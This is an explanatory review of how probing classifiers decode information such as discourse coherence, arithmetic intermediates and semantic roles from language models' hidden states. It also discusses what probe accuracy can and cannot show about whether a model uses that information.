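# Decoding discourse coherence from language models: what probes can and cannot show

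## What a probe is and what coherence is

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, and no engineer decided what any of them should represent. Researchers use probes, also called diagnostic classifiers, to find out what information these numbers contain. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as whether a verb is singular, from the model's internal numbers alone. Early studies dealt with grammar and sentence meaning. More recent ones deal with coherence, the property of a text whose parts fit together into one consistent, connected meaning. Researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows, mainly because a model can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

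### From text to hidden states

The model first cuts the text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. Each piece becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list. The list for one word piece at one layer is called a hidden state. A text of 20 word pieces in a model with 32 layers therefore gives 640 hidden states, each often several thousand numbers long.

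Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write the state h at layer l, leaving out some rescaling, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention + MLP.

The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately. Because both steps add to the state rather than overwrite it, information that enters at an early layer can persist to the final layer whether or not any later step uses it.

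At the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for each item in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal is calculated from the model's output, whereas a probe uses the hidden states computed before that output.

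### Fitting a probe

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, describes the general framework. An original model is trained on its own data for its own task, and a probe is trained afterwards on different data to predict something else. Only the original model's hidden states connect the two.

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the experiment alters it.
2. Run labelled texts through it and store a hidden state h for each, with its label y (say, "coherent" or "incoherent").
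3. On some of the texts, fit the probe p(y|h) = softmax(Wh + c).
4. On the remaining texts, count how often the probe's most probable label is the right one.
5. Compare that figure with chance.

In the formula, W is a table of weights with one row per label, and c holds one constant per label. Fitting adjusts both to give the correct labels of the training texts as much probability as possible. With two labels, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and labels the text "coherent" if the sum is above a threshold and "incoherent" if it is below. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe classifies each text by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

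Step 4 is essential because a probe can have enough weights to fit almost any set of labels. If each state has 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 training texts, some weighting of those numbers will almost always sort all 1,000 texts correctly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Only accuracy on texts that weren't used to fit the probe therefore counts as evidence.

Chance accuracy depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. Two equally common labels give 50%, but if 80% of the texts are coherent, a probe that always outputs "coherent" scores 80% without using the states. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* reports classifiers that identified which of six stimuli a person was seeing from activity in visual areas of the brain, with 63.08% accuracy against a chance level of 16.67%. The size of the test set affects how far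 guessing tends to stray from chance. On 500 texts with two balanced labels, random guessing will score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 out of 20 experiments.

A probe's score can be hard to interpret even when it is far above chance. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Some researchers compare the score with that of a probe on a randomised copy of the model, which is often surprisingly high. Others use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much the probe can memorise.

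Three choices affect the result, and the first is the layer. The model computes each layer from the one below, so a layer as a whole cannot contain information about the text that the layer below lacked. (A single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.) A powerful enough probe could therefore find in the first layer anything it finds in the twentieth. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Even if one can decode from the retina which object a person sees, it does not follow that the retina recognises objects. Comparing layers is informative only if the probe is weak enough to fail at some of them. Researchers using such comparisons and other methods have found that lower layers deal more with local features of language and higher layers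 with global ones. Coherence spans sentences, so one would expect it to be easier to decode from higher layers.

Researchers also have to choose which word position to probe. In a model that generates text from left to right, the state at a given word reflects only that word and the ones before it. A probe for incoherence therefore has to use a state at or after the word where the text goes wrong. Researchers often use the state at the last word piece or an average over all of them. Trying every layer and position and reporting the best test score would overstate how well the probe performs, so a careful study picks the layer and position using a third set of texts.

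The remaining choice, which matters a lot for coherence, is between a linear probe, like the one in the formula, and a non-linear probe, which replaces W with a small network. For example, a hidden state might contain two numbers. The first is +1 if the person in sentence one is a woman and −1 if a man, and the second encodes the gender of the pronoun in sentence two in the same way. The pronoun fits when the numbers agree. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, because no single straight line separates the two agreeing cases from the two clashing ones. A non-linear probe can get all four right, but only by comparing the numbers itself. A linear probe's success on a real model is therefore better evidence that the model had already made the comparison.

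Another reason neuroscientists often prefer linear probes is that a linear read-out resembles what the next brain region could do with the signal. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this reasoning applies poorly to language models, because most steps between layers are non-linear. A later layer may well be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

### Coherence, cohesion and labels

Training a coherence probe requires deciding which texts are coherent. *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (Farag, Valvoda et al., 2020) describes coherence in terms of how the parts of a text connect to convey a meaning at the level of the whole document. Cohesion is more superficial and consists of the visible links between sentences, such as repeated words, pronouns and connectives like "because". The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other.

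Hockenmaier's university course, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, gives an example of a text that is cohesive but not coherent: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." The pronoun links the sentences, but the second has no apparent bearing on the first. If a woman takes the same train and the second sentence is "She had to attend a conference", the text is coherent because the second sentence gives a reason for the trip, although the only visible link is still one pronoun. A text can also be coherent without such links, as in "A storm crossed the valley last night. Three roads are under water." No pronoun, connective or repeated word connects these sentences, but readers can tell that the storm caused the flooding.

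Hockenmaier also asks whether the reader tried to make sense of the spinach text, perhaps by supposing that Istanbul's spinach is worth a very long train ride, and most people do try. Coherence depends partly on what a reader knows and is willing to assume, and adding a sentence at the start can make a seemingly incoherent text coherent. Labeling a text "incoherent" is therefore always a simplification, and researchers have done it in several ways.

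The easiest way to get labeled examples is to shuffle the sentences of a well-written text, then label the original coherent and the shuffled version incoherent. This can produce a great many examples, but shuffling damages cohesion too. In one pair of sentences that Farag and colleagues use, a man called Tyrese joins a gym, and then the membership lets him work out for a year. If the sentences are swapped, "him" and "the membership" both appear before anything they could refer to, so a probe could detect the swap from the pronoun alone.

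Other labels come from theories of what makes a text coherent. Some researchers ask annotators to mark the rhetorical relation between neighbouring clauses, such as explanation or contrast. Others record which entities (the people and things a text mentions) appear in each sentence and in what grammatical role. In a coherent text, these tend to follow regular patterns from one sentence to the next. Such labels capture only part of coherence, since the spinach text refers to John consistently but is still incoherent.

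A subtler method uses words that presuppose an earlier event. "Ana had been to Rome once. In May she went to Rome again" is coherent. It becomes incoherent if the first sentence is replaced with "Ana had never been to Rome", because "again" requires an earlier visit. The city's name and the pronoun link the sentences in both versions, so a probe cannot use those links to tell the versions apart. It could still use the word "never", so the rest of the data has to include coherent texts with "never" in them.

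Surprisal provides a check based on the model's output probabilities. If "again" gets a much lower probability after "never", the model's predictions are sensitive to the clash. But surprisal doesn't measure coherence either, because an unusual word in a sensible text also has high surprisal.

### Present, extractable, used

Probing came to language models from brain research. In the early 2000s, neuroscientists began training classifiers on patterns of brain activity to predict what a person was looking at. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the standard steps: recording the activity, selecting a region, fitting a classifier (usually a linear one) to some of the recordings and testing it on the rest. According to Belinkov, the first comparable studies of language technology appeared in 2015 and examined vectors for single words. Several groups extended the idea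 in 2016. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) tested whether vectors for whole sentences record who did what to whom, and noted the resemblance to brain decoding. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016) studied small networks trained on arithmetic and introduced the term "diagnostic classifier". Veldhoen and colleagues kept the probe linear because they thought it should read out information and leave complex computation to the network.

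In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, an extended version of that work, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) took high accuracy to indicate that the network computes the information in question, and low accuracy to suggest that its hidden states lack it. Both inferences are weaker than they look, and we can see why by separating three claims that the word "encodes" tends to blur.

The weakest claim is that information is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, would predict the property from the hidden states better than chance. For a property of the text itself, this is almost trivially true of a whole layer, since the first layer already contains the words. A stronger claim is that the information is *extractable*, or decodable, meaning that a specified kind of probe predicts the property on new texts. Probing experiments measure this directly. A probe can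 fail even when the information is present, as the example of the woman and the pronoun showed. A third claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that the information affects a specified output. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal numbers to see what happens to its output.

A toy model makes the gap between the last two claims exact. Let the hidden state consist of two independent numbers, (a, b), each either +1 or −1. Say that a records whether the text is about the weather and b whether it is coherent. The model can output only two words, "rain" and "bread", and it computes

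p("rain") = 1 / (1 + e^(−3a)).

A linear probe can read b correctly on every text, old or new, by putting a positive weight on b and zero weight on a. In a coherent text about the weather, p("rain") is 0.95. Switching b from +1 to −1 leaves it at 0.95, because b does not occur in the formula, while switching a lowers it to 0.05. A probe for a would also have scored 100%, so probe accuracy doesn't show which of the two numbers affects the prediction.

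Looking at the outputs without intervening might not help. If the researcher's weather texts all happened to be coherent and all the others incoherent, b would predict the word "rain" perfectly without influencing it.

Barez and colleagues point out that a model's states may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, as one would expect when each layer adds its output to the existing state. Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar case in two of the brain's visual areas, V1 and MT+. Most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all, yet classifiers decode direction more reliably from V1. This is probably because of a response bias in V1 that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. The neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas, quoted in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural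 Networks* (2024), make the general point that "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation".

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the trouble to a missing question about the receiver. In a thermostat, the current in the wire counts as information because the heater responds to it. An engineer who measures the current has shown only that an engineer can read it. Likewise, in the toy model the probe is a receiver for b and the output formula is not.

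Whether a model uses coherence therefore depends on which output we consider. Suppose the toy model has a second output, the probability that the text ends here, which depends only on b. The hidden state and the probe's perfect score do not change, but the model now uses coherence to compute the probability of ending, though still not to compute the probabilities of "rain" and "bread".

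## Probes for arithmetic and sentence meaning in constructed examples

Coherence depends on how the parts of a text combine, but a probe can often predict the correct label without combining them, for instance from a single word such as "never". Several groups have therefore written artificial inputs in which no single word reveals the label. Most of this work uses sums and single sentences, where a rule can generate both the inputs and the correct labels.

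### Bracketed sums

Hupkes and colleagues invented a small language whose words are "plus", "minus", two brackets and the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The meaning of an expression is its value, so (10 − (5 + 3)) means 2. Moving the brackets can change the meaning, so ((10 − 5) + 3) means 8.

Eight of the networks trained on this language processed each expression in an order fixed in advance by its brackets. The other 40 were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a single hidden state, here a list of 15 numbers. Half of these 40 were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have extra components that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. Each recurrent network learned to output the value of the whole expression from examples with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also handled lengths missing from their training, up to nine numbers,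 though their errors grew slowly with length. The probing experiments used the best GRU.

Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures the network might be following. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately: at an opening bracket it stores the result so far and starts again from zero, and at the closing bracket it combines the two results. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, so it has to track whether an earlier minus sign reverses the next operation. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1, the two procedures hold these values:

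| After reading | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

After reading the 3 in 5 − (2 − 3), the recursive procedure has stored the 5 and holds 2 − 3 = −1. The cumulative procedure has already computed 5 − 2 = 3. It then adds the 3, because the minus sign before the bracket reverses the one inside it, and gets 6.

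Both procedures end with the right answer but produce different intermediate values. To find out which one the network follows, Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict each sequence of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative procedure was currently adding or subtracting, with 98–100% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

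Testing two hypotheses on the same hidden states is more informative than comparing one probe with chance. The cumulative probe, however, did very well when the brackets pile up on the left, as in (((5 − 7) − 2) + 4), but poorly when they pile up on the right, as in (5 − (7 − (2 + 4))). On the left-heavy expressions, both strategies produce the same intermediate values because no earlier result has to be stored while another is computed, so success there doesn't favour either one. Support for the cumulative strategy therefore has to come from expressions with mixed bracketing. The probe's predictions also drifted at every word, whereas a running total would change only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the network integrates information more gradually than their procedure does.

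The network's output layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so a linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for what that layer could use. But the experiment did not test whether altering the running total would change the answer.

Similar probes work on large language models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that linear probes on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B decoded the running sum and the carry with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24. The study compared the probes with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which word it would rank highest. The logit lens found little until layer 30, so the probes could decode the intermediate results about six layers before the output layer could.

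Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.2-3B expressions with three numbers and kept the 4,401 that it answered correctly. In 63.6% of them, the intermediate result was the logit lens's top candidate at some layer. A linear probe also predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model should apply a given operator first or second. However, the expressions follow only 24 patterns of operators and brackets. With an ordinary random split, the same patterns would appear in training and test, and the probe could reach 100% just by recognising them. The researchers got better evidence by swapping some of the values between the hidden states of the two operators, which changed the model's top answer in several cases.

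### Who did what to whom

Semantic roles in a sentence are the counterpart of bracketing in arithmetic. The agent of a verb performs the action, and the patient undergoes it. Ettinger and colleagues collected active and passive sentences containing the word "school" and tested whether a probe could identify the school as the agent or the patient.

They tested three sentence encoders, which are programs that turn a sentence into one vector (a list of numbers). Two, GloVe and Paragram, averaged fixed vectors for the individual words. The third, Skip-Thought, was a recurrent network trained to predict the neighbouring sentences. Each probe was trained on 1,000 sentences and tested on 500 new ones. As a preliminary check, probes had to detect whether "school" occurred in a sentence, and they scored 100% with all three encoders. When probes had to identify the school's role, accuracy was 47.98%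 with GloVe, 48.57% with Paragram and 91.15% with Skip-Thought.

The averages were bound to fail. An averaging encoder computes

s = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n,

where each e is the vector of one word, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. "The school helped the student" and "The student helped the school" therefore get exactly the same vector, and any probe, however powerful, must give both the same label and be wrong about one. Passive sentences add "was" and "by", but these words occur whether the school is helping or being helped. The information is therefore absent from these vectors, not just hard to extract.

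Skip-Thought's 91.15% is harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues warned that in sentences this simple, an encoder could do well by retaining word order alone, since the agent either comes before an active verb or follows "by". They proposed relative clauses to break that pattern. For example, "The school that hired the professor recommended the researcher" contains the string "the professor recommended the researcher", but the school made the recommendation.

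*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) did this with a sentence generator. A researcher specifies part of an event, such as a professor helping someone, and the program fills in the remaining people, verbs, tense, voice and negation. A small grammar then turns the event into a sentence. Because the program starts from the event, it can label every sentence without human annotators. All the nouns refer to people, and any of them can perform any of the verbs, so a probe cannot identify the agent from plausibility alone.

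The role task also became more general. The probe received a noun, a verb and a sentence vector and decided whether the noun was the agent of the verb. Since the answer depends on the combination of these inputs, a linear probe was not enough, and the researchers used a small network with one hidden layer. They trained it on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. The noun and verb pairs in the test never appeared as questions in training, so the probe could not raise its score by memorising, for example, that professors tend to help.

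For the negation task, every sentence had two verbs and one "not", and the probe had to decide whether a given verb was negated. Adverbs separated "not" from its verb, as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". Some of these adverbs appeared only in the test set.

An averaging encoder served as an alarm. Researchers call this a bag-of-words model, because it keeps the words and discards their order. If it beats chance on a task that requires order, the data must contain some other cue. The precaution had a precedent: in an earlier study by Adi and colleagues, a bag-of-words model reached 70% on a word-order task, presumably because some words tend to precede others in English generally. Ettinger and colleagues also replaced the sentence vectors with random ones, and separately the noun and verb inputs, and accuracy fell to chance each time. (These checks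 don't measure selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on arbitrary ones.)

Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Encoder | Does the noun come before the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| SDAE (trained to restore corrupted sentences) | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, reading forwards | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
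| Skip-Thought, reading both ways | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent (trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another) | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

On 1,000 balanced questions, guessing scores between about 46.9% and 53.1% in 19 out of 20 experiments. The bag of words scored within that range on role and negation but slightly above it on word order. Ettinger and colleagues attributed the higher score to a small bias in the pairs they asked about.

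Skip-Thought's role score fell from 91.15% on the simple sentences to about 63% here. The two experiments used different probes and questions, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much word order had helped. But the harder question format can't fully explain the drop, because the word-order task also supplied a noun and a verb, and the same encoders scored at least 86% on it. InferSent did no better than chance on roles, although judging whether one sentence follows from another seems to require knowing who did what.

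The high negation scores may have a shallow explanation. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the encoders had linked "not" to the next verb, however many adverbs came between. An encoder that reads backwards meets the verb before the "not" and can't use this rule, which might be why the two-way version of Skip-Thought did worse. (Each of its two halves also had only half as many numbers to work with.)

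### Phrases in transformers

The encoders in these experiments predate transformers. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and three related models on two-word phrases. They first compared the similarity of the models' vectors with people's similarity ratings for 3,345 phrase pairs. The two agreed well for the better ways of building a phrase vector. But similar phrases often share words, which could partly explain the agreement, so Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same two words in opposite orders. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" as close in meaning (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1), but "law school" and "school law" as much less similar (0.38).

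On these pairs, the correlation with human ratings often fell to roughly zero. Placing the phrases in full sentences raised the correlation somewhat, but it was still below 0.3 at best.

Comparing whole vectors could miss information stored in only a few of their numbers, so Yu and Ettinger also trained a probe with a hidden layer to recognise paraphrases. It did very well on ordinary pairs. They then made every pair share exactly half its words, so the probe had to match "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure" and not with "data infrastructure". Accuracy dropped to slightly above 50%, or about 60% at best with sentence context. Most of the probe's original success had evidently come from shared words.

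Larger models show a related pattern for whole sentences. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but reverses the roles. In four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the similarity of the hidden states followed the grammar rather than the roles, unlike people's similarity ratings. A search through subsets of the hidden state also found little role information. Some attention heads did distinguish the roles regardless of grammar, so the models had computed who did what, but the result had little influence on the hidden state for the whole sentence.

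### Roles and relations in newer models

A probe for roles can succeed only if the hidden state records which word fills which role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a formula for how a model might do this. Each word has a filler vector f and each role has a role vector r. For "the actor will see the chef", the hidden state should be approximately

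h = W · vec(f(actor) ⊗ r(subject) + f(see) ⊗ r(verb) + f(chef) ⊗ r(object)) + b.

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other to give a table. Then vec writes the table out as one long list, and W and b convert that list into a hidden state. If the role vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the table has one column per role, with "actor" in the first and "chef" in the last, so exchanging the two nouns changes the table. Without the role vectors, the sum would be a bag of words, and exchanging the nouns would leave it unchanged.

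The formula also explains why a linear probe could work. Take a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other roles. Multiplying the table by this vector is a linear operation that leaves only the subject's filler. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to the hidden states of several models at the full stop and computed probes directly from the fitted formula. For Qwen3-8B, these probes identified the subject from 77 occupations with 99.70% accuracy and the object with 98.31%. Probes trained in the usual way scored 99.93% and 99.87%.

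These figures are far above the 63% of 2018, but the task was easier. Every sentence had the form "the … will … the …", so the subject was always the first noun, and a probe for the first noun would have scored just as well. This may also explain why the result differs from that of Denning and colleagues, who mostly read the hidden state at the full stop too. Both of their comparison sentences put the nouns in the opposite order from the original. If the state mainly records which noun came first, probes will be near-perfect on a fixed template even though the state doesn't separate roles when the grammar varies.

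Zhang and McCoy also gave models a sentence about a linguist seeing a student, followed by "the student will be seen by the", and changed the hidden states by the difference their formula predicts between one subject and another. This had almost exactly the same effect on the next word as copying in real hidden states from the sentence with the other subject, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in three models. This is evidence that the models use the subject information, at least to complete the passive sentence.

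*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) separated role from word order. It used descriptions from five domains, including family trees, metro maps and people who follow or help one another. The program that generated the descriptions chose at random between "the pilot follows the teacher" and "the teacher is followed by the pilot", and it shuffled the order of the facts. Each description ended with a list of the people in a fixed order, and the probe read the hidden states at that list. People mentioned close together earlier in the text were therefore not necessarily close together in the list.

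The polar probe applies one learned matrix B to the difference between two people's hidden states:

δ = B(h₁ − h₂).

The length of δ should reflect how many relations separate the two people, and its direction should show the type of relation, with "follows" and "is followed by" pointing opposite ways. Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B, the scores reached about 0.80 for distance and 0.50–0.70 for type, depending on the domain. The scores were near zero on an untrained copy of the model, so the probe's success didn't come from the words alone.

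The probe still scored fairly well on new wordings, such as "pursues" for "follows", but considerably lower on names that were not in its training data. Larger examples reduced the scores even more. In examples about who follows or helps whom, adding just two people cut the score for relation type by more than half.

Adding a relation's direction to the hidden state of the correct answer made the model more likely to give that answer to a question about the description, and subtracting the direction made that answer less likely. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where the probe also worked best. The model therefore appears to use this information to answer questions.

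### Known cues and unnatural text

Surface cues in natural text often reveal the answer. Ettinger and colleagues cite a widely used set of sentence pairs in which spotting a negation is enough to identify 86.4% of the contradictions. Denning and colleagues raise the same problem for roles, since a reader who sees that a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and kicking can work out who kicked what without using grammar. With constructed text, researchers know which cues they have removed and can use a bag-of-words model to check for others. They can still miss a cue, as happened with the "next verb" rule, which a bag-of-words model would not have detected because the rule depends on word order.

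Text constructed this way is strange. Ettinger and colleagues defended this in 2016, arguing that people can interpret "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" without finding it plausible, and that such a phrase is unlikely to have appeared in an encoder's training data. But when a model fails on strange text, the strangeness may be the cause. Yu and Ettinger acknowledged that two-word phrases are unusual inputs for transformers. One of the models they tested, XLM-RoBERTa, had a correlation of zero on the reversed phrases alone but the highest correlation of all the models when the phrases were placed in sentences.

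Researchers can check whether a probe fitted on constructed text also works on more natural text. Diego-Simón and colleagues did this for descriptions of where objects stand, using test texts that a language model wrote in four languages with more varied wording. Their probe still performed well above chance. They did not report the same test for descriptions of who follows or helps whom.

A further problem is that coherence labels are hard to generate. The 2016 proposal noted that a program can label whatever follows from a sentence's grammar, but that plausibility may need human judges. Grammar is enough to determine who recommended the researcher, but not whether liking spinach has anything to do with taking a train to Istanbul.

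## Probes for discourse structure in annotated and shuffled texts

Researchers who can't generate coherence labels with a program can derive them from existing documents, either by using linguists' annotations or by reordering and replacing sentences. Both methods supply plenty of natural language, but they also reintroduce the surface cues that Ettinger and others worked to keep out of constructed sentences.

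### Seven tasks for seven models

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) froze seven models and trained a small network on the hidden states of each layer in turn. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are encoders, which read a text in both directions. GPT-2 is a decoder, which reads from left to right and predicts the next word. BART and T5 have an encoder followed by a decoder. All seven are tiny by current standards, with at most about 120 million parameters.

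Three of the seven tasks come from rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree. The leaves are clause-like units, and each branch point joins two stretches of text by a relation such as cause or elaboration. Often one stretch is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other supports it.

- **Next sentence:** pick the real continuation of a passage from four candidates.
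- **Ordering:** put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order.
- **Connective:** choose which of 15 words, such as "but" or "because", joins two clauses.
- **Nuclearity:** decide which of two stretches is the nucleus, or whether both are.
- **Relation:** name the rhetorical relation between two stretches, from 18 labels.
- **Segmentation:** find the boundaries between the clause-like units.
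- **Story ending:** choose the better of two endings for a four-sentence story.

The table gives the English scores at each model's best layer. Koto and colleagues did not report what a constant guess would score, but readers can calculate it from the task design and the published label counts.

| Task | Constant guess | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
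| Ordering (rank correlation) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Connective | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Nuclearity | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Relation | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Segmentation (F1) | – | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Story ending | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

(F1 combines the share of real boundaries that the probe found with the share of its proposed boundaries that were real.)

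Choosing the next sentence was easy, with scores of 0.8 or more for most models. Ordering stalled near 0.4 for all of them. The measure is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sentences and d is how far each one lies from its correct place. With five sentences, moving the first to fourth place and keeping the rest in sequence gives exactly 0.4. Scores fell as the number of sentences grew.

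The best layer varied by model and task. BERT did best overall in layers 7–10 of 12, ELECTRA in its last three layers and BART in its encoder. RoBERTa's segmentation score peaked at layer 2, while scores for story endings tended to be higher in later layers. The best layers were similar in BERT models for Chinese, German and Spanish, and in a larger English BERT.

GPT-2 was clearly weak at segmentation and worse than most of the other models at ordering, and Koto and colleagues concluded that pure language models struggle with discourse. But GPT-2 scored within 0.02 of RoBERTa on nuclearity, relations and connectives.

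### What the words give away

Koto and colleagues compared frozen with fine-tuned layers and tried two ways of summarising a text's hidden states. They did not report a bag-of-words baseline or a test on untrained copies of the models. GPT-2's first layer is a rough substitute for the bag-of-words baseline, because its states have been through only one attention step and their average should still be close to a bag of words. A probe on that layer scored 0.86 for the next sentence, 0.73 for story endings and 0.55 for relations. On the five tasks with a fixed set of answers, the first layer accounts for roughly 70–90% of GPT-2's eventual gain over a constant guess.

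In one of the next-sentence examples, the passage is about a capsized ship and the correct continuation is about a search for missing people. The wrong candidates are about a broadcaster, opposition politicians and a bombing, so the topic is enough to find the answer. *ALBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the model of that name, reports that a model trained to recognise the next sentence learned to detect topics but did no better than chance at telling whether two passages were in the right order.

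The other tasks have cues too. In one example from the connective task, the missing subject in "Slipped into the room with him" suggests that "and" joins it to "Two men nudged the door open". Many rhetorical relations come with a connective such as "because". Punctuation and words like "which" help with segmentation, and pronouns help with ordering, as in the example of Tyrese and the gym.

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) describes a classifier that chose the right story ending 72.4% of the time without reading the story, because people write right and wrong endings in different styles. GPT-2's first layer did about as well. Koto and colleagues knew of these biases but had to use the older version of the test because the answers to the corrected one were not public.

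### Original and shuffled articles

In the shuffle test, a model has to tell an original text from a shuffled copy. Researchers usually run it on *Wall Street Journal* articles. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (2020), for example, uses 20 shuffled copies of each article. Farag and colleagues trained eight models to give the original a higher coherence score than its copies. The models ranked the two correctly in 74.1% to 97.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The best one averages BERT's hidden states over each sentence, compares neighbouring sentences and averages the results over the article.

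Farag and colleagues then gave the same models two-sentence texts from simple stories and from news reports. They made the news examples by hand as an early kind of matched pair. In one, a government paper describes the burden on firms, and the next sentence begins "It found". The incoherent versions change this to "He found", or have firms fill in "cups" instead of "forms".

| Change to the text | Comparisons | Best model on shuffled articles (%) | Other seven models (%) |
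|---|---|---|---|
| Story sentences swapped | 1,871 | 75.4 | 69.3–84.6 |
| Second story sentence replaced at random | 1,871 | 71.0 | 48.5–54.5 |
| News sentences swapped | 30 | 86.6 | 80.0–93.3 |
| One news sentence replaced at random | 60 | 78.3 | 45.0–71.6 |
| Wrong pronoun in news | 30 | 76.6 | 53.3–70.0 |
| Wrong noun or other word in news | 30 | 80.0 | 46.6–63.3 |

Most of the models could detect a swap but not an irrelevant sentence. People got 94.5% right on a sample of the random replacements. Further training on such replacements raised the best model to 94.8%, but none of the others passed 69%. The results for pronouns are less certain, because someone guessing on 30 pairs would usually get between 10 and 20 right. Only two of the eight models got more than 20.

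A model can be nearly perfect on whole articles and much worse on two sentences, partly because shuffling an article disrupts many transitions. Shuffling 20 sentences leaves, on average, about one of the 19 original transitions intact. If a model recognised the better of two transitions only 70% of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 19 such comparisons would be right 97% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but combining many weak signals can still produce an excellent score.

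The signal may also have nothing to do with meaning. Farag and colleagues found that about 2% of the articles open with a pronoun, compared with 7% of sentences in general, so an opening pronoun suggests shuffling. To test whether the models relied on this cue, they put a phrase such as "More specifically" before the pronoun in swapped news sentences. The models still detected 76.6–96.6% of the swaps, so they weren't relying on the opening word alone.

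In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the shuffle test for less than ten minutes, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. This made them distrust the test, since the model had probably learned to recognise shuffling itself. They recommended testing only models that had never trained on shuffled text, and they made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences. When a 20-sentence article is shuffled in blocks of five, at least 16 of the 19 transitions between sentences stay the same. On news articles, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 95.3% with single sentences to 85.3% with blocks of five, while human accuracy fell from 97.5% to 94%. On Reddit posts, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 53.8%.

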